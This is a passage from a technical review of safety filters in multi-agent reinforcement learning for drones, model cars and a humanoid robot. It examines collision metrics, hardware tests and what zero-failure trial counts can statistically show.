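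The probability bound does not cover the robots with limited acceleration in the table above. For them, an additional error from the discrete time step can use up most of the buffer, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements instead. In training, too, only the filter for robots that change velocity instantly has a safety proof. Its constraints are hard, whereas the filter for robots with limited acceleration may relax its constraints when it finds no solution. No collisions occurred during training with either filter.

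### A zero-violation claim with violations

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that their method consistently achieves "zero-violation" safety. They train an ordinary MARL policy for the task and freeze it. A graph neural network then learns a correction by imitating a barrier filter, and the agents execute the policy's action plus a multiple of this correction. No quadratic program checks the result during use.

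The three-page paper contains no safety theorem. Deng and colleagues argue that minimizing violations of the barrier condition during training ensures that agents stay safe indefinitely. As with other learned barrier functions, the loss covers only sampled states and can remain above zero even on those. The imitation targets depend on the quadratic program having a solution and a correct dynamics model.

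The method does not make exploration safe either, although Deng and colleagues list this as a contribution. The original policy learns without safety constraints, and the correction network learns partly from unsafe transitions.

In the test, agents had to cover landmarks without coming closer than 0.18 to each other or leaving the permitted area.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
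| MAPPO, no safety constraint | 0.3118 | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0841 | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.0329 | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 0.0226 | 72.7% |

The new method reduced violations by about 90 percent compared with MAPPO and covered almost as many landmarks. This is a good compromise, although some violations remained. MACPO had a slightly lower violation rate, but the difference is smaller than the spread that Deng and colleagues report for either method.

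It is also unclear what the rate measures. Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, but that would give 0.171 for their method instead of the reported 0.0329. If 0.0329 is a share of time steps, a full episode of 200 steps contains between six and seven unsafe steps on average. If it is a share of episodes, about one in 30 contains a violation.

### The same collisions in different units

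Studies also differ in whether they measure training or evaluation, and whether a filter corrects the actions.

| Study | Phase | Filter | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Evaluation | On | Vehicles that reach their destination | 93–99% |
| Xu and colleagues, unsafe policies | Evaluation | On | Collisions per km | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues, further training | Training | On | Collisions per km | 0 |
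| Xu and colleagues, after further training | Evaluation | Off | Collisions per km | 0.04 |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Training | On | Recorded collisions | 0 |
| Gadipudi and colleagues, local sensing | Evaluation | Off | Episodes with a collision | 0 of 1,800 |
| Deng and colleagues | Evaluation | Learned correction | Violation rate, unclear unit | 0.0329 |

An invented example shows how much the unit used to report collisions matters. In each of 100 runs, ten vehicles each drive 1 km in 1,000 steps. In 20 of the runs, two vehicles collide once and overlap for five steps.

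| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Collisions per km, counted once per vehicle | 0.04 |
| Runs with at least one collision | 20% |
| Vehicles without a collision | 96% |
| Vehicle-steps without a collision | 99.98% |

A safety rate of 99.98 percent and a collision in every fifth run are two measures of the same traffic. Safety rates also differ in what they measure, since Qin and colleagues report a share of time, while GCBF+ and DGPPO report a share of agents. The share of runs with a collision rises with the number of agents and the length of a run.

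Measures of task success can completely fail to reflect collisions. In the tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, robots could continue after touching something, so SAC brought every robot to its goal even though 98.3 percent of episodes contained a collision. In the tests by Ahmad and colleagues, a crash ended the trip and lowered the success rate, but a timeout lowered it in the same way without putting anyone in danger.

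## Physical tests and the statistics of zero collisions

In many of the simulations, the robots moved exactly as the filter's model predicted. Real robots measure their positions with some error and respond late to commands, and drones also disturb each other's flight. Several teams have tested their policies on hardware, but only after training them in simulation, and they kept the policies fixed during the tests. None of the multi-agent studies named so far trained physical robots under a proven guarantee.

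### Drone flights

Zhang and colleagues flew the GCBF+ policy, trained together with a neural barrier function, on up to eight palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotors. In the main test, six drones started on a circle and each swapped places with the one opposite. They did this 32 times without a collision. Six drones also succeeded in all eight runs with large fixed obstacles. In two further demonstrations, drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at will, and four drones landed on ground robots driving in a circle. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either demonstration.

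The policy had learned to control point masses by setting their acceleration directly. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so the team sent the drones target positions and velocities instead of accelerations. To produce these targets, a laptop computed the accelerations 50 times per second and simulated how the point masses would move over 50 milliseconds. An external tracking system supplied the drones' actual positions. The Crazyflies carry no laser scanners, so the laptop calculated what a scanner would have measured.

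Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies in a three-agent simulation with a filter, then flew them without the filter on groups of three and five Crazyflie drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In those 17 flights, the drones' centers were never less than 18 cm apart, 5 cm more than the 13 cm at which propellers touch.

In both studies each drone acts on its own observation, but one ground computer received all the positions and calculated all the actions. The drones did not have to detect their neighbors with onboard sensors or wait for messages from them. Choi and colleagues kept a filter on during their three-drone flights, although their proof covers only pairs.

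### Model cars at a junction

In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to hardware without further training ("zero-shot"). The lab uses 1:18 scale cars, 22 cm long, and locates them with an overhead camera. Three policies trained on a simulated intersection with four cars and were then tested with three cars on a larger map that also has a highway loop and ramps.

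The team compared three settings: the original simulation, a "digital twin" (a more detailed simulation with sensor and actuator errors and a vehicle model fitted to logs of real driving), and the physical cars. They did 27 runs of 18 seconds in each setting, without a safety filter.

| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance driven outside the lane per 100 m | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
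| Simulation | 0.37 | 46.0 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m | 0.73 m/s |

The physical cars collided roughly 50 times in about 1 km of driving, about twelve times the rate in simulation. Only overlaps of at least three time steps (0.3 seconds) counted as collisions. The team used three cars because preliminary tests with five produced too many collisions.

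Part of the increase comes from the control software. The simulation applies the policy's actions directly, while the digital twin and the real cars use an additional controller that follows a planned trajectory. This controller also explains why lane keeping was slightly better outside the original simulation. Because the digital twin and the physical cars share the same software, the difference between them, 2.4 collisions per 100 m, better measures the effect of the hardware. That difference is also less certain, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the runs are treated as independent.

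The benchmark shows how an unprotected policy degrades but does not test whether a filter would have prevented the collisions. Xu and colleagues leave laboratory tests of their backup-horizon filter to future work. At a scale of 1:18, the 10 cm clearance in their theorem shrinks to less than 6 mm, and a position error of 3 mm per car would be enough to eliminate it.

### A humanoid trained behind a filter

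Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a single robot with a barrier filter and then removed the filter. Their theorem concerns a point robot that sets its velocity $v$ directly. The filter enforces $\nabla h\cdot v\ge-\alpha h$ at the start of each time step $\Delta t$, and the margin then satisfies

$$h(x_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(x_0)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t},$$

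where $\mu$ is the largest error that one step can cause because $h$ is not exactly linear. With $\alpha=1$ per second and $\Delta t=0.01$ seconds, an error of 0.1 mm per step can add up to a violation of 1 cm. As the time step shrinks, the last term goes to zero. The theorem thus bounds the violation during filtered training, but it does not cover the policy once the filter is off.

It also requires a smooth $h$, but the $h$ in the team's navigation test is not smooth. It is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever the nearest object changes. Suppose the robot is 1 cm from an obstacle on its left and 2 cm from one on its right. The filter checks only the nearest obstacle, so it would allow a 3 cm step to the right, into the other obstacle.

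Yang and colleagues tested four training methods in 1,000 random simulated environments. The safety reward penalizes actions that violate the barrier condition or that the filter has to correct.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

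A policy trained with the filter alone did worse without it than a policy with no safety training. Adding the reward fixed most of this, but the failure rate still rose from 1.0 to 7.3 percent when the filter was off. Training with the reward alone did almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The benefit of training with the filter as well appeared only when random errors of 20 percent of the maximum speed disturbed the motion. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7 percent of environments, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the reward alone.

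Yang and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, then tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They ran it without a filter because they consider the robot's state estimates too noisy for one. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high on which a policy without the method stumbled. They do not report the number of trials, so we cannot calculate a failure rate. The proof does not apply either, because a walking humanoid only approximately follows the velocity the policy chooses.

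### What hardware takes out of the margin

The required clearance has to cover the errors that hardware adds. For two robots approaching each other at speed $w$, a simple budget for the clearance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ 2e+2s+w\tau ,$$

where $e$ is the largest position error of each robot, $s$ the largest distance by which it misses its planned position, and $\tau$ the delay before a command takes effect. With 5 cm available, as between the drones of Gadipudi and colleagues, and assumed errors of $e=s=1$ cm, 1 cm remains for the delay. At a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, this covers 20 milliseconds, a single cycle of a controller that runs 50 times per second. Beerwerth and colleagues blame sensor noise, actuator delay and communication latency for the extra collisions of the physical cars, but they do not report how large each was.

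For cars, an error in speed can matter more than one in position, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², underestimating the speed by 0.1 m/s makes the predicted stopping distance 17 cm too short. Noise can also make the filter fail even when nothing has moved. If the certified margin is 1 cm and the position estimated from the next camera image is 2 cm closer to the neighboring car, the measured state lies outside the certified set, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the filter problem has a solution. A larger clearance can keep the true state safe, but the software still needs a rule for this case, such as braking.

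Computation time is the only delay with published measurements. The filter of Xu and colleagues took about 14 milliseconds per step in the traffic replay, an estimate for a fast laptop processor with one core per vehicle. The computers on the laboratory's model cars are too weak even to run the motion planner. In 14 milliseconds, two cars driving toward each other at 10 m/s each get 28 cm closer, almost three times the required clearance. If the delay is known, a filter can avoid most of this loss by predicting the state at the moment the command will take effect and starting its calculation there. Only the variation in the delay then needs a margin.

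The length of the control step can use up a safety margin even without sensor or motor errors. Gadipudi and colleagues simulated robots with limited acceleration and a 50-millisecond control step approaching an obstacle at a deliberately difficult angle. The robots lost 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. They lost none of it when they approached head-on, so a test with only head-on encounters would have missed the problem.

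A lost message causes only a small position error at first, but the error grows with the square of the time. If a car misses one broadcast and assumes that its neighbor continues at constant speed, a neighbor that brakes at 6 m/s² is 3 cm from the assumed position after 0.1 seconds and 27 cm from it after 0.3 seconds. Under the decentralized filter of Xu and colleagues, a car that extrapolates would also have to tell its neighbor or leave room for the difference.

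Airflow affects drones that pass close to each other, especially one that flies below another. The flights of Gadipudi and colleagues took place at a single height, which avoids the strongest effects. The earlier rule for model error gives a rough estimate of the margin required. If the air pushes a drone toward its neighbor 0.1 m/s faster than the model predicts, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the margin can fall short by $0.1/2$ m, or 5 cm. The closest drones were also 5 cm from contact.

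### How much a clean record shows

The earlier calculation for frozen barrier networks also works for hardware tests. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability $p$ per run follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For small $n$ the exact value is a little below $3/n$, and one observed failure raises it considerably. The table gives exact bounds and includes the corridor flights of Def-MARL, the method with a cost budget.

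| Flight test | Runs | Failures | Upper bound on the failure probability per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, six drones swap places | 32 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, six drones with fixed obstacles | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| Def-MARL, three drones | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Def-MARL, seven drones | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| Gadipudi and colleagues, three or five drones | 18 | 1 | 24% |

The drones may be much safer than these bounds suggest, but the flights cannot show it. A policy that crashed in one in twelve runs would have a 6 percent chance of completing 32 runs without a crash.

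Driving tests can use distance instead of the number of runs. At a constant rate of $r$ collisions per kilometer, the probability of no collisions in 115 km is $e^{-115r}$. This probability falls to 5 percent at $r\approx0.026$, or one collision in 38 km. This rate is the upper bound for the roundabout replay of Xu and colleagues if collisions are independent and conditions stay the same. Vehicles in the same period of traffic influence one another, so counting the 112 recorded periods as the trials is safer. Up to 2.6 percent of such periods could then contain a collision.

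Showing that collisions occur less than once in 100,000 km takes about 300,000 km of driving without a collision. The replay covered 115 km in 4.4 vehicle-hours, so at that pace the test would take about 11,500 vehicle-hours.

The replay was also a simulation that satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. Brakes, sensors and drivers are different on a real road, so the bound of one collision in 38 km does not apply there.

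### A policy that changes between trials

The bound also assumes that every trial has the same failure probability, which is false during training. Suppose 100 successive policies each complete 30 trips without a collision. With 95 percent confidence, the average failure probability over the whole training period is at most about 0.1 percent. But the latest policy has completed only 30 of the 3,000 trips, so its bound is almost 10 percent, and the next policy will not have been tested at all. If an update had raised the latest policy's failure probability to 5 percent, that policy would still have had a 21 percent chance of finishing its 30 trips without a collision.

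Testing every policy for 3,000 trips before the next update would take 300,000 trips, and the vehicles would have no safety guarantee during those tests. In Xu and colleagues' filtered training, the algorithm updated the weights after every 3.4 minutes of simulated traffic.

A proof for a fixed filter avoids this difficulty because it covers every policy. Tests are still needed to check whether the proof's premises hold on the actual machines, but much of that evidence remains valid after a policy update. Suppose a team performs 300 emergency stops in the conditions where the cars will train, and every stop reaches a deceleration of at least 5.5 m/s². With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of such stops fall short of that value. The team can then set the filter's braking limit to 5.5 instead of 6 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance at 10 m/s from 8.3 to 9.1 m. New network weights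 do not change the brakes, but a policy that drives faster or brakes more often may heat them more than the tests did.

One percent is still too much if training involves thousands of emergency stops. The filter therefore needs either a limit well below the weakest stop on record or a check during operation that compares each predicted state with the measured one and ends the episode when the error exceeds the allowance.

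Such a check also gets more information from each run than a count of collisions does. The fixed-horizon filter that Xu and colleagues tested had no collisions in 60 runs, which gives an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the collision probability. But the filter lost its guarantee in 14 of those runs, which a count of collisions does not show. Gadipudi and colleagues plan a similar check for drones without a filter, in which each drone calculates in flight how much its own action violates the barrier condition.
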